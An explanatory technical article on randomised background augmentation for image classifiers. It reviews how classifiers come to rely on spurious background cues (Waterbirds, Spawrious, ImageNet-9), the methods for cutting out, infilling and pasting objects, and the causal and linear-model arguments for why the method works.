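# Randomised background augmentation against spurious correlations, and its limits

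## How image classifiers come to rely on backgrounds

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fish". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. Because objects tend to appear in typical places, such as ducks on ponds and camels on sand, a network can produce the right label largely from the background. A network that does this often gives the wrong label when the object appears somewhere else.

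Randomised background augmentation, or background randomisation, is a training method that targets this failure. A program cuts the object out of each training image, pastes it onto a random background and keeps the label, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The pixels treated as the object are called the foreground, and the map that marks them is called the mask. Whether the method is worth using depends first on how much classifiers rely on backgrounds, which varies considerably with the model and how reliance is measured.

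### Waterbirds on water

Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Photographers mostly find waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so in a typical set of bird photographs the background predicts the label quite well. But the background does not determine the label, since a duck in a bamboo grove is still a waterbird.

The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not where people use the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as this one does. Others come from how the data was collected. For example, if the only photographer who signs pictures supplied all the waterbird photographs, the signature would also predict the label. Whether a feature is spurious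 depends on the task. Someone sorting the same photographs by habitat would need the water and would be misled by the birds.

A shortcut is a feature that a model has learned to use because of a spurious correlation. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation without a model trained on it learning the shortcut. The core feature is the feature of the object that determines the label, here the bird's appearance.

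Ordinary training does nothing in particular to steer a model towards the core feature. It minimises average error on the training images as they are, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training searches for the network $f$ with the smallest

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Bird pixels and water pixels enter this sum on the same terms.

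Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the standard test case for this shortcut, in 2020 by pasting birds from one photo collection onto land and water scenes from another. Its images fall into four groups, each defined by a label and a background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule that uses only the background ("water means waterbird") gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%. Only the other 240 images push the network to use the bird, and a very large network may memorise exceptions like these instead, as Steinmann and colleagues note.

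A network that recognised the birds would get all 4,795 right, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the network learns to rely on the background. The background is also easier to learn. Roder and Schweighofer point out that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image. A stretch of blue can cover most of the frame, while the shape of a bill or a foot takes up few pixels and changes with the bird's pose. Once the network has learned to use the blue, its error on 95% of the images is already small, so little error remains to drive further learning.

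Researchers call this preference for easy features simplicity bias, but it doesn't fully explain why networks rely on shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks used a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the core feature, and other work in which they used the shortcut because the core feature was noisier.

Average accuracy hides the problem as long as the test images resemble the training images. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

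$$\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

The pure background rule scores 95% on average over the training set and 0% on its worst group. Real networks show a smaller gap. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary training on a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, that had been pretrained on other images. It scored 93.6% over the whole test set and 74.9% on the worst group. When they removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore improve accuracy greatly, even when they make up only 5% of the data.

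*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests reliance on backgrounds more directly by masking out the bird in 1,000 Waterbirds test images. With the bird masked, a trained model still correctly labelled 91% of the landbirds on land and 97% of the waterbirds on water, but only 30% of the landbirds on water and 35% of the waterbirds on land. When the background was masked instead, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The masks came from the model's own preprocessing, so parts of the bird may have remained in the background images, but the results match what a background shortcut would produce.

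### Spawrious, ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Waterbirds has only two labels and two kinds of scene. Spawrious, which Lynch and colleagues released in 2023, has four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) and six backgrounds (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain), and all its images come from a text-to-image generator. It has two settings:

- In the one-to-one setting, each breed has its own usual background, and a tenth of the training images show a further background that all four breeds share. The test then pairs each breed with a background that it never had in training.
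- In the many-to-many setting, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair. The test swaps the pairs, and the training data contain very little that would contradict the shortcut.

Each setting has an easy, a medium and a hard version, though the names are a rough guide to difficulty at best. With ordinary training, Roder and Schweighofer got a worst-group accuracy of 34.5% on the medium one-to-one version and 71.7% on the hard one.

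Both datasets show that a model fails when the scene changes, but they are less good for measuring how much of the failure comes from the scene's link to a class and how much from the image looking odd. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 to separate these two causes. They grouped part of ImageNet, the large photo collection that most vision researchers train on, into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They then made several edited versions of this dataset, five of which matter most here.

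| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG | hidden under a black rectangle or a repeated strip of background | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | random background of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | random background of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | random background of the next class in the list, so always a wrong one |

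The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain pasted objects, and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background that can cause errors whatever the new scene is. The subtraction mostly cancels the effect of pasting and leaves the effect of the background's class. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs would mix the two effects.

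Using Mixed-Same instead of Original as the baseline makes a large difference. For a ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues measured accuracies of 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would attribute a loss of 19.9 points to the background, but the background gap, which is the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, is 6.0 points.

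### What the 2020 measurements found

Backgrounds carry information about an image's class. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks only on images without the object, the networks reached about 40–50% accuracy, both on other background-only images and on the original photographs, compared with 11% by chance. This does not show that a normally trained network uses the background when the object is in plain view.

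The gaps ran from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on an enlarged set of the nine classes, so a wrong background misled these models even when the right object was in front of it. Backgrounds can also help, since the model got roughly a third of the test images right only by using them.

In the study's most quoted result, 87.5% of foregrounds had at least one background that made the classifier return the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since a foreground counts if even one of the candidate backgrounds has this effect. But some backgrounds affected many foregrounds. The strongest insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of non-insect objects as "insect".

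The ImageNet networks' smaller gaps are still not fully explained. One idea was that telling 1,000 fine classes apart forces a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog appear against similar backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on the same images with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, and the gap shrank by 2.3 points, to 13.3. Varying the amount of training data sixteenfold did not noticeably change the gap. Training on Mixed-Rand was the only thing they tried that nearly closed it.

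Better networks also depended less on backgrounds, though they still used them. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet images. With a white patch over the object, a small ResNet-18 named the right class in 0.89% of images, and the strongest network listed, trained on far more data, did so in 5.88%. Some of these correct answers may come from objects left uncovered, such as ants that the annotators had not marked, but those objects were present for every network. Yet when the object was kept and the background replaced with plain white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy. Both findings can hold because a network can improve at recognising scenes and improve even more at recognising objects, so that the scene decides fewer cases when both are visible.

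### Newer models

The closest modern counterpart to the 2020 figures suggests that background reliance persists, at least in one type of model. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language encoders, networks that learn from captioned pictures, on about 92 million images. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's output, using the Original images of ImageNet-9, and tested it on the mixed versions. Two of the encoders use established training objectives, InfoNCE (also used by OpenAI's CLIP) and SigLIP. The third uses the team's new method, LeVLJEPA. The background gap is the difference between a classifier's accuracies on the mixed versions.

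| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (Xiao and colleagues) | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes (Xiao and colleagues) | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE encoder (Kuhn and colleagues) | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP encoder (Kuhn and colleagues) | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.1 |
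| LeVLJEPA encoder (Kuhn and colleagues) | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.3 |

Gaps of 11 to 12 points are near the top of the old ImageNet range and just below the range for networks trained on the nine classes. This makes sense because the encoders learned from broad data and only the final linear layer learned from the nine classes. These are mid-sized research models, so the results are better evidence about training methods than about the best available systems.

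The comparison in the table also depends on the choice of baseline. Kuhn and colleagues compare the mixed versions with Original and conclude that their method is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because it loses 17.2 points on Mixed-Rand, against 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. But their method is level with SigLIP on the background gap. Most of its advantage over SigLIP comes from a smaller loss on Mixed-Same, where the new background still belongs to the right class.

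Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two CLIP models and a SigLIP model on Waterbirds without further training. The models classified birds by matching each image to short text descriptions. The researchers pasted every test bird into four scenes, keeping its size and position fixed, which produced 23,176 images. Moving a bird from its usual kind of scene to the other kind lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, and moving a mismatched bird to its usual kind raised accuracy in all twelve. Changing the scene type also shifted the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the two labels, 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as swapping in another scene of the same type. The type of background therefore matters, but a fair part of the shift comes from changing the background at all.

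Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, ran similar swaps on ten models, five CLIP- or SigLIP-style models and five that generate text answers, and found that the swaps barely changed accuracy. Misleading text in the image or prompt lowered it far more. The two results are probably compatible, because a background can shift a model's scores in a consistent direction without changing many answers. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, argue that Waterbirds is a poor test for multimodal models because it was designed for classifiers trained on its own skewed training set. A model that never saw those 4,795 images could not have learned their particular shortcut from them.

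That argument has limits. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model from Alibaba that answers questions about images, on Waterbirds and told it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group, both below the ordinary ResNet-50, and it did markedly worse without the instruction. CLIP scored only 31.5% on its worst group, though some of its errors may come from the class names. Sahoo and colleagues let their models skip roughly the tenth of images they were least certain about. On the rest, OpenAI's CLIP was wrong 27.9% of the time when it had to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", but 12.6% when it could match the image to 200 species names. On Spawrious, where the objects are ordinary dogs, Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP never scored below 79.6% on the worst group.

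Photographs of everyday objects contain the same kinds of associations that the model learned in training. Hosseini and colleagues sorted photographs of an object by whether they included the things that usually appear with it, then tested whether models could detect the object. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini detected it 88.0% of the time with these companions present and 67.6% without them. The method keeps the most damaging cue for each object, which raises the average difference, and photographs with and without a companion also differ in other ways.

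In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept the photographs fixed and changed the question. In a small test of 50 questions, GPT-5 made no errors about objects that suited the scene. On questions where the scene suggested the wrong answer, such as one about a train in an office, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was about 61 out of 100. The unexpected objects may also have been harder to see, so the scene may not explain the whole drop. On the team's full benchmark of 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

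In the cleanest of these comparisons, Mohammad and Younis erased an object from each of 100 photographs, left the things that usually appear with it in place, and asked 30 open models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The models' average probability of wrongly answering "yes" was 27 percentage points higher for the erased object. The gap was still 23 points after the researchers dropped 20 images in which a detector could find traces of the erased object.

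## The procedure: cutting out, filling in and pasting

Researchers have used quite different tools for each step of background randomisation. AutoBackSwap, which Roder and Schweighofer published in June 2026, is a good example to follow in detail because it includes every step and they tested most of their choices separately.

### AutoBackSwap step by step

The method uses two helper networks. A detector marks which parts of an image belong to the object, and a generator fills holes in pictures. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$ and background type $a$, such as water or land. Preparation then works as follows:

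1. The detector produces the mask $m$, which is 1 at every object pixel and 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiplying the image and the mask pixel by pixel gives the foreground, $x_{fg} = x \odot m$. Multiplying by the reverse of the mask gives a background with a hole in it, $x_{bg} = x \odot (1-m)$.
3. The generator fills the hole, a step called infilling.
4. The foreground goes into a collection $\mathcal{F}$ with its label $y$, and the filled background goes into a collection $\mathcal{B}$ with its type $a$.

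This happens once per image. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random foreground from $\mathcal{F}$, with its label.
2. Draw a background type, giving each type the same chance, and then a random background of that type from $\mathcal{B}$.
3. Paste the foreground onto the background.
4. Update the classifier with the ordinary training loss, using the foreground's label.

A sparrow photographed in a forest might therefore appear on a lake in one round and on a beach in the next, always with the label "landbird". The loss is the same as in ordinary training, and only the images change. After training, the classifier works on whole, unedited photographs and no longer needs the helpers. Roder and Schweighofer considered showing the classifier only the cut-out object, but that would require a reliable mask for every new photograph and slow down every prediction.

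They make two masks per image from the scores the detector gives each part of it. They apply a strict threshold when cutting out the foreground, so that little of the old scene comes with it, and a looser one when cutting the hole to be filled in, so that no part of the object stays behind. Otherwise the generator might continue a leftover wing into a new bird. They set both thresholds by looking at sample images, and an automatic rule gave almost identical results.

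### Finding the object

Waterbirds includes exact outlines of its birds, but most datasets lack such outlines, so Roder and Schweighofer ignored them in their main experiments. One annotator divided each of 287 training images, about 6% of the total, into a 16 × 16 grid and marked every patch that contained part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network trained on these grids then produced masks for the whole training set. Coarser grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 substantially reduced worst-group accuracy, however many images were labelled. Finer grids helped a little, but only when enough images were labelled.

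For the earlier ImageNet-9 dataset, Xiao and colleagues started from rectangles that annotators had already drawn around ImageNet objects. Within each rectangle they ran GrabCut, a 2004 algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They kept only images with exactly one rectangle and removed bad cut-outs by hand from the test set only.

Foreground masks can be made without human labels. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, used a saliency detector, a network that marks whatever stands out in a picture. Theirs learned from 2,500 unannotated images. Such a detector has no information about which object the label refers to, so its mask can cover several objects. A prominent boat beside a duck, for example, could be included in the mask and pasted with the duck onto every new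 background.

*Decompose-and-Compose* gets its mask from an ordinarily trained classifier, by keeping the parts of the image that most affect the classifier's prediction. These parts may be the shortcut, so the method tries both the mask and its reverse and keeps whichever gives the better worst-group accuracy on validation images. This comparison requires some images whose groups are known. On Waterbirds, the original mask gave 88.4% and the reversed one 22.6%, so the model's predictions depended mostly on the birds. On Dominoes, a dataset that joins a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that usually predicts the label, the original mask gave 19.6% and the reversed one 89.2%.

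For everyday objects, the simplest option now is a segmentation model that takes a text prompt. Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3, one such model from 2025, to find the dogs in Spawrious. With the prompt "dog", it failed on fewer than 0.1% of the images. They still see a use for the small detector, because SAM 3 is about 30 times larger and may do poorly on industrial or scientific images unlike its training data.

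A prompt can also be too narrow. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, applied background randomisation to the whole of ImageNet, where some class names are obscure. They prompted a similar model, Grounded SAM, with both the class and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse", and generated up to three candidate masks per image. To choose among them, they used six classifiers already trained on ImageNet. If $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the six give to the correct class $c$, the score of a candidate is

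$$\log \bar{p}_c(x_{fg}) + \log\bigl(1-\bar{p}_c(x_{bg})\bigr) + 2\log\left(1-\left|\frac{\text{size}(x_{fg})}{\text{size}(x_{bg})}-0.1\right|\right).$$

The first term is high when the classifiers recognise the cut-out object, and the second when they no longer recognise the class in the filled background. The last term discourages very large masks. This is a sensible check, but the six classifiers learned from unedited photographs and may rely on backgrounds to identify the class. If they do, they will still classify a lake with no trace of the bird as "waterbird", and the score would favour a mask that also removes part of the lake.

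### Filling the hole

Roder and Schweighofer fill the hole with AOT-GAN, a network trained to complete pictures. They compared it with much cruder fills: scrambled patches from the rest of the background, scrambled single pixels, the background's average colour, a fixed grey, and noise. AOT-GAN did best, but it beat the fills made from the image's own pixels by only about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of overall accuracy. The fixed grey and the noise did worst.

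A likely reason is that a bad fill carries no information about the label. If a duck-shaped smudge remains on a lake, for example, it will appear behind both landbirds and waterbirds.

Removing the old object from the background improved accuracy. Nauen and colleagues first pasted objects onto ordinary photographs that still contained their own objects. A small vision transformer (a common type of image network) trained this way reached 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Using infilled backgrounds instead raised accuracy to 68.7%. If a dog is pasted into a photograph of a cat, the cat is still in the picture, so the label "dog" describes only one of the two animals. Better infilling made no consistent difference. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, replacing the infilling model LaMa with a slower one raised one network's accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered another's by 0.5. LaMa processed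 about 14 times as many images per hour.

Xiao and colleagues avoided learned infilling for another reason. A network that has seen many flowers with insects on them may fill a hole in a flower with an insect, which would return the removed object's class to the "empty" background. They instead took the largest strip of background outside the object's rectangle and repeated it across the image. The result looks artificial, but it contains only what was already in the scene.

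### Choosing the new background

Plain backgrounds are the easiest to make, but training only on them works badly because the network isn't trained to ignore real scenes. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on objects against black and another on objects against random real backgrounds (the Mixed-Rand version of ImageNet-9). The first network scored 84.2% on objects against black, but only 35.9% on objects against random real backgrounds and 54.6% on the original photographs. The second scored 71.5% on random backgrounds and 73.2% on the originals.

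Plain backgrounds are less of a problem if unedited photographs remain in the training data. In one variant, Ryali and colleagues replaced the background with a random shade of grey, but only with a set probability. In another, they used a tiled background from a different image in the same batch, the small set of images that the model processes together during training.

The new backgrounds can also come from outside the training set. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, compared three sources while studying how trained networks represent objects internally:

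- photographs from Places, a large collection of scenes
- patchworks that divide the image into eight irregular cells and fill the cells with pieces of scene photographs
- scenes from a text-to-image generator, in categories such as jungle, desert and ocean

An outside photograph may already contain the object that the program is about to paste. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore ran a pretrained classifier on the backgrounds and excluded any for which the top five predictions included the object's class.

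Backgrounds from the training set can be drawn in several ways. Drawing by type, as in the algorithm above, requires a record of whether each scene shows water or land. Roder and Schweighofer avoid this in their main experiments by drawing a class at random and then a background from any image of that class. They also tried drawing from all backgrounds regardless of class. The table shows their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 training images that contradict the shortcut. The share of water backgrounds follows from the group sizes in the full training set.

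| How to draw the background | Water backgrounds | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| By background type | 50% | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| By class | 50% | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| From all backgrounds | 26% | 93.1 | 91.7 |

Drawing by class works almost exactly like drawing by type here, because 95% of waterbird images show water and 95% of landbird images show land. Drawing from all backgrounds puts three quarters of both waterbirds and landbirds on land, because most of the photographs show landbirds. The proportion is the same for both kinds of bird, so the background still does not predict the label. The remaining half-point difference is within the variation between training runs.

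The choice of background must not depend on the object's label. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Next, where every object has a background from the next class in the list, so the network could still use the background to predict the object's class. It scored 78.1% on test images built the same way and 48.5% on images whose backgrounds matched the object's own class.

To test whether implausible pairings, such as a fish in a living room, reduce accuracy, Nauen and colleagues restricted which backgrounds each object could be given. On TinyImageNet, their small vision transformer reached 69.9% accuracy when each object kept its own infilled background, 75.5% with backgrounds from the same class and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. An even smaller network did about equally well with same-class backgrounds as with backgrounds from any class. Variety seems to matter more than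 plausibility, even though the test images were ordinary photographs in which the scene usually suits the object.

### How many images to edit, and where to put the object

AutoBackSwap edits every training image. When Nauen and colleagues did the same, their network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 68.7%. It rose to 81.2% when they mixed in unedited photographs and increased the share of these during training. On TinyImageNet, fixed shares of 20% to 50% unedited photographs added 1.3 to 2.3 points, the best increasing schedule added 2.8, and a decreasing schedule added only 0.3.

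These results do not show that AutoBackSwap should do the same. Unedited photographs bring the spurious correlation back into training. On Waterbirds, 95% of birds originally appear on their usual kind of background, against about 50% after randomisation. If a share $p$ of the training images is unedited, the figure becomes

$$0.95\,p + 0.5\,(1-p),$$

which is 72.5% when half the images are unedited. That may be a good trade if the model will mostly work on scenes like those in the training set. It is a worse one if the scenes will change, which is the case AutoBackSwap is for.

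Pasting also makes it easy to change the object's size, position and angle. Roder and Schweighofer resize, move and rotate each foreground, and report that this improves results further. Nauen and colleagues draw the object's size from a range between two fractions, the fraction of its own photograph that the object filled and the fraction of the background's photograph that the removed object filled. They widen this range by 30% at each end. This gave about 1 point more on TinyImageNet than using sizes close to the average of the two fractions. They then place the object anywhere with equal probability, which worked about a point better than favouring the centre or the edges. They also blur the object's outline slightly to hide the cut, which added 0.2 points or less on ImageNet.

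### Training on images with the object removed

All these variants train on images that contain the object. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, also used the empty scenes. From each training image they make two more:

$$x_{keep} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \hat{x}, \qquad x_{remove} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \hat{x},$$

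where $\hat{x}$ is the fill. The image $x_{keep}$, which they call factual, has the object and a new background, and it keeps the label $y$. The image $x_{remove}$, which they call counterfactual, has the old background and no object, and its label is "not $y$". The loss for each training image has three terms:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(x_{keep}), y) - \log\bigl(1 - p_y(x_{remove})\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unedited image, and the second is the same loss on the image with a new background. In the third, $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$. If the network gives an empty lake a 90% probability of being a waterbird, this term adds 2.3 to the loss. If the probability is 10%, it adds 0.1.

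Chang and colleagues tried two other penalties for the empty scenes. Pushing the network towards equal probabilities for all classes worked poorly. Pushing it towards equal probabilities for all classes except $y$ worked less well than the term they chose.

With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the chosen term makes each empty lake act as a landbird example. The term therefore counteracts the link between water and waterbirds more than it teaches the network to ignore water. The results fit this reading, since adding only the empty scenes to ordinary training raised accuracy from 76.1% to 85.6% on birds with the unusual background and lowered it from 98.4% to 95.2% on birds with the usual one.

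Those figures are for holes filled by an infilling network, and the quality of the fill matters a great deal in this method. Filling the hole with shuffled pixels gave 71.7% accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, which is worse than ordinary training. Plain grey and tiles both gave about 82%, though results differed by several points between runs. The fill matters more here than in AutoBackSwap, where the difference was 2 points, because here the filled images are the only ones labelled "not $y$". If the fill is obvious, the network can learn to recognise it and learn nothing about the lake. Even the outline of the hole can reveal the object, so on ImageNet-9 Chang and colleagues removed the whole rectangle around the object.

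For the images that keep the object, the new background can be noise, shuffled pixels or a tiled background from an image of a different class. With two classes, the last option would put every waterbird on a landbird's background, which would reverse the correlation if the edited images were used alone. This is avoided because the loss also includes the unedited image, so each bird appears equally often with a background from either class.

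Roder and Schweighofer regard this as the earlier method closest to theirs. They object mainly that it needs a mask or rectangle for every training image and that its extra loss terms may be hard to balance.

### Backgrounds painted by a text-guided editor

Newer systems can skip the pasting by using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. Some of these models can leave the object's pixels unchanged and repaint the rest of the photograph to match a written description of a new scene.

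*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this with the model FLUX.1-Fill. The system still starts from a mask of the object, but it reverses the mask so that everything except the object becomes the hole. It then fills this hole four times per training image, once for each of four fixed prompts. For Waterbirds, two prompts describe water (a calm blue ocean and a misty lake at sunrise) and two describe land (a rocky mountain landscape and a mossy forest floor), so every bird appears twice on each. The 4,795 training images yield 19,180 new pictures.

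In principle, the editor can match the lighting and the ground to the object, which pasting cannot do. But the object keeps its position and size, so those cues remain. Writing the prompts also required knowing that water and land were the problem, whereas AutoBackSwap requires knowing only that the problem lies somewhere in the background.

Nauen and colleagues have two further objections to generated backgrounds. A generator has its own biases, so its scenes may differ from those the classifier will be used on, whereas recombining a dataset's own backgrounds changes only which object appears with which scene. Generation also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run again for each new picture. On ten ImageNet classes, preparing the data took 99.8 GPU-hours with AGA, a method that pastes objects onto generated scenes, and 2.5 with ForAug. Once the cut-outs and backgrounds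 are stored, recombining them makes each training step only about 1% slower. All four networks they tested were also more accurate with ForAug than with AGA, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. However, ForAug also varied the objects' size and position, so the improvement may not be due to the real backgrounds alone.

*DDB* (2025) uses an editor more sparingly, repainting chosen regions of training images to create combinations the dataset lacks, rather than giving every object several new scenes. It uses textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the editor from example pictures, so that a prompt can refer to something ordinary words describe poorly. Because some edits fail, it then filters the results using an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions and estimates of how much each part of the image contributed to them.

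## Why randomising the background removes its influence

Most of these procedures leave the training loss unchanged, so they must work by changing the images. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with a water background contain a waterbird, compared with under 2% of images with a land background. If every bird is pasted onto a randomly drawn background, both figures become 23%, the share of waterbirds in the whole set. The background then no longer helps predict the label, so a network cannot reduce its error by using it.

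The argument depends on some assumptions about the images. It also describes the best possible classifier, which may differ from the one that training produces.

### Randomising as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, put the argument in causal terms, using cows and camels. A photograph taken in Switzerland is likely to show a cow and also likely to show a green pasture. The country affects both the animal and the landscape, even if neither affects the other:

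$$\text{landscape} \leftarrow \text{country} \rightarrow \text{animal}$$

A common cause like this is a confounder, and it makes the landscape predict the animal. The link disappears if someone sets the landscape without regard to the country, for example by moving a cow to a desert or carting sand to a pasture. This is an intervention. For a background $b$ and a label $y$, Ilse and colleagues write it as $do(b)$, and its effect is

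$$P(y \mid do(b)) = P(y).$$

In words, the label is as likely with this background as with any other.

Nobody is going to move thousands of cows, but editing the photographs afterwards can have the same effect. Suppose nature and the camera turn background features $b$ and object features $o$ into an image $g(b, o)$. Ilse and colleagues require that editing the finished image gives the same result as changing the background before taking the photograph:

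$$\text{edit}(g(b, o)) = g(b', o),$$

where $b'$ is a random new background. They had simpler edits in mind, such as random changes of colour or rotation, but the condition applies equally to cutting and pasting.

Making the background independent of the label is not quite enough. A plain black background is also independent of the label, but Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on black backgrounds performs poorly on real scenes.

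With random backgrounds, the same bird keeps its label on water and on land, so a network that reacts to the background increases its loss. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the network's score in favour of the correct label. A network that gives a certain duck a score of 2 on every background has a loss of 0.13. A network that gives it 5 on water and −1 on land has the same average score, but its average loss is 0.66.

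Randomising the background removes only the background's influence. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) considers several confounders at once, which can correlate the core feature with several irrelevant features. If the photographer's signature also predicts the label, it will still do so after the backgrounds are randomised, as long as the edit leaves the signature in place.

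### What the argument assumes

Roder and Schweighofer assume that the foreground alone determines the label, that the background determines the background type, and that a binary mask separates the foreground from the background. The edit must also change only the background.

The label sometimes depends on the background as well as the foreground. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wildlife cameras, where the habitat helps to identify an animal that is blurred or partly hidden. Gao and colleagues therefore randomise only the misleading parts of the background.

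A mask may also fail to separate the object from its background. If a strip of water stays attached to a duck's legs, it goes with the duck into every new scene and still predicts "waterbird". An edit can also damage the object so badly that the original label is wrong, which makes the edited image a false accept.

Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually cannot verify that an edit changes all the background features and none of the object's. They argue that an imperfect edit can still help if it removes more misleading than useful information. To choose between edits, they train a second classifier to predict which source, such as a hospital or camera, each edited image came from, and prefer the edits that make this hardest. A similar test could work for pasted images. If a classifier could predict a bird's original scene from the edited picture better than from the bird alone,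 the edit would have left traces of that scene.

### A linear model of shortcuts

The causal argument applies when every image gets a random background and there are no other shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified model that also allows for several shortcuts, only some of which the edits randomise. A shortcut is called *covered* if the edits randomise it and *uncovered* otherwise.

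The model has two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each image consists of a few numbers, one for the core feature and one for each shortcut:

$$x_{\text{core}} = y\,Z_c\,a, \qquad x_j = y\,Z_j\,b_j \quad \text{for shortcut } j.$$

$Z$ is $+1$ if the feature agrees with the label and $-1$ if it indicates the other label. The core feature agrees with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ agrees with probability $\rho_j$. For a given label, the features agree or disagree independently of one another. The constants $a$ and $b_j$ are the features' magnitudes, meaning how strongly they appear in the image. The classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds the results and returns the sign of the sum.

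The salience of a feature is the weight it carries in the trained model's decision. For a classifier trained by logistic regression on unlimited data, Alavi shows that the saliences are

$$s_c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

A feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a salience of 2.20. A feature that agrees half the time has a salience of zero.

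For an image whose core feature agrees with the label, the classifier is right exactly when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agreeing}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{uncovered, disagreeing}} s_j \;>\; 0.$$

Randomised shortcuts do not appear in this rule. The hardest case is an image on which every remaining shortcut disagrees with the label, and the classifier gets it right if the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of those shortcuts. Randomising every shortcut is therefore not always necessary, although randomising one can reduce accuracy on images where another is misleading.

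Alavi tested the rule on simulated data. With 100,000 training examples, it differed from the fitted classifiers in 0.39% of 7,680 cases, all of them near ties. With 1,000 examples, it differed in 3.8% of cases.

### Why the covered weight becomes zero

In the logistic case, the classifier minimises its average loss by giving each label its true probability. Because the features are independent once the label is known, each feature separately adds its salience to the label's log-odds or subtracts it. A randomised background agrees with the label half the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 1 and the background contributes $\log 1 = 0$.

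The weight of an uncovered shortcut is $s_j / b_j$, so a background that shows up twice as strongly gets half the weight and has the same influence.

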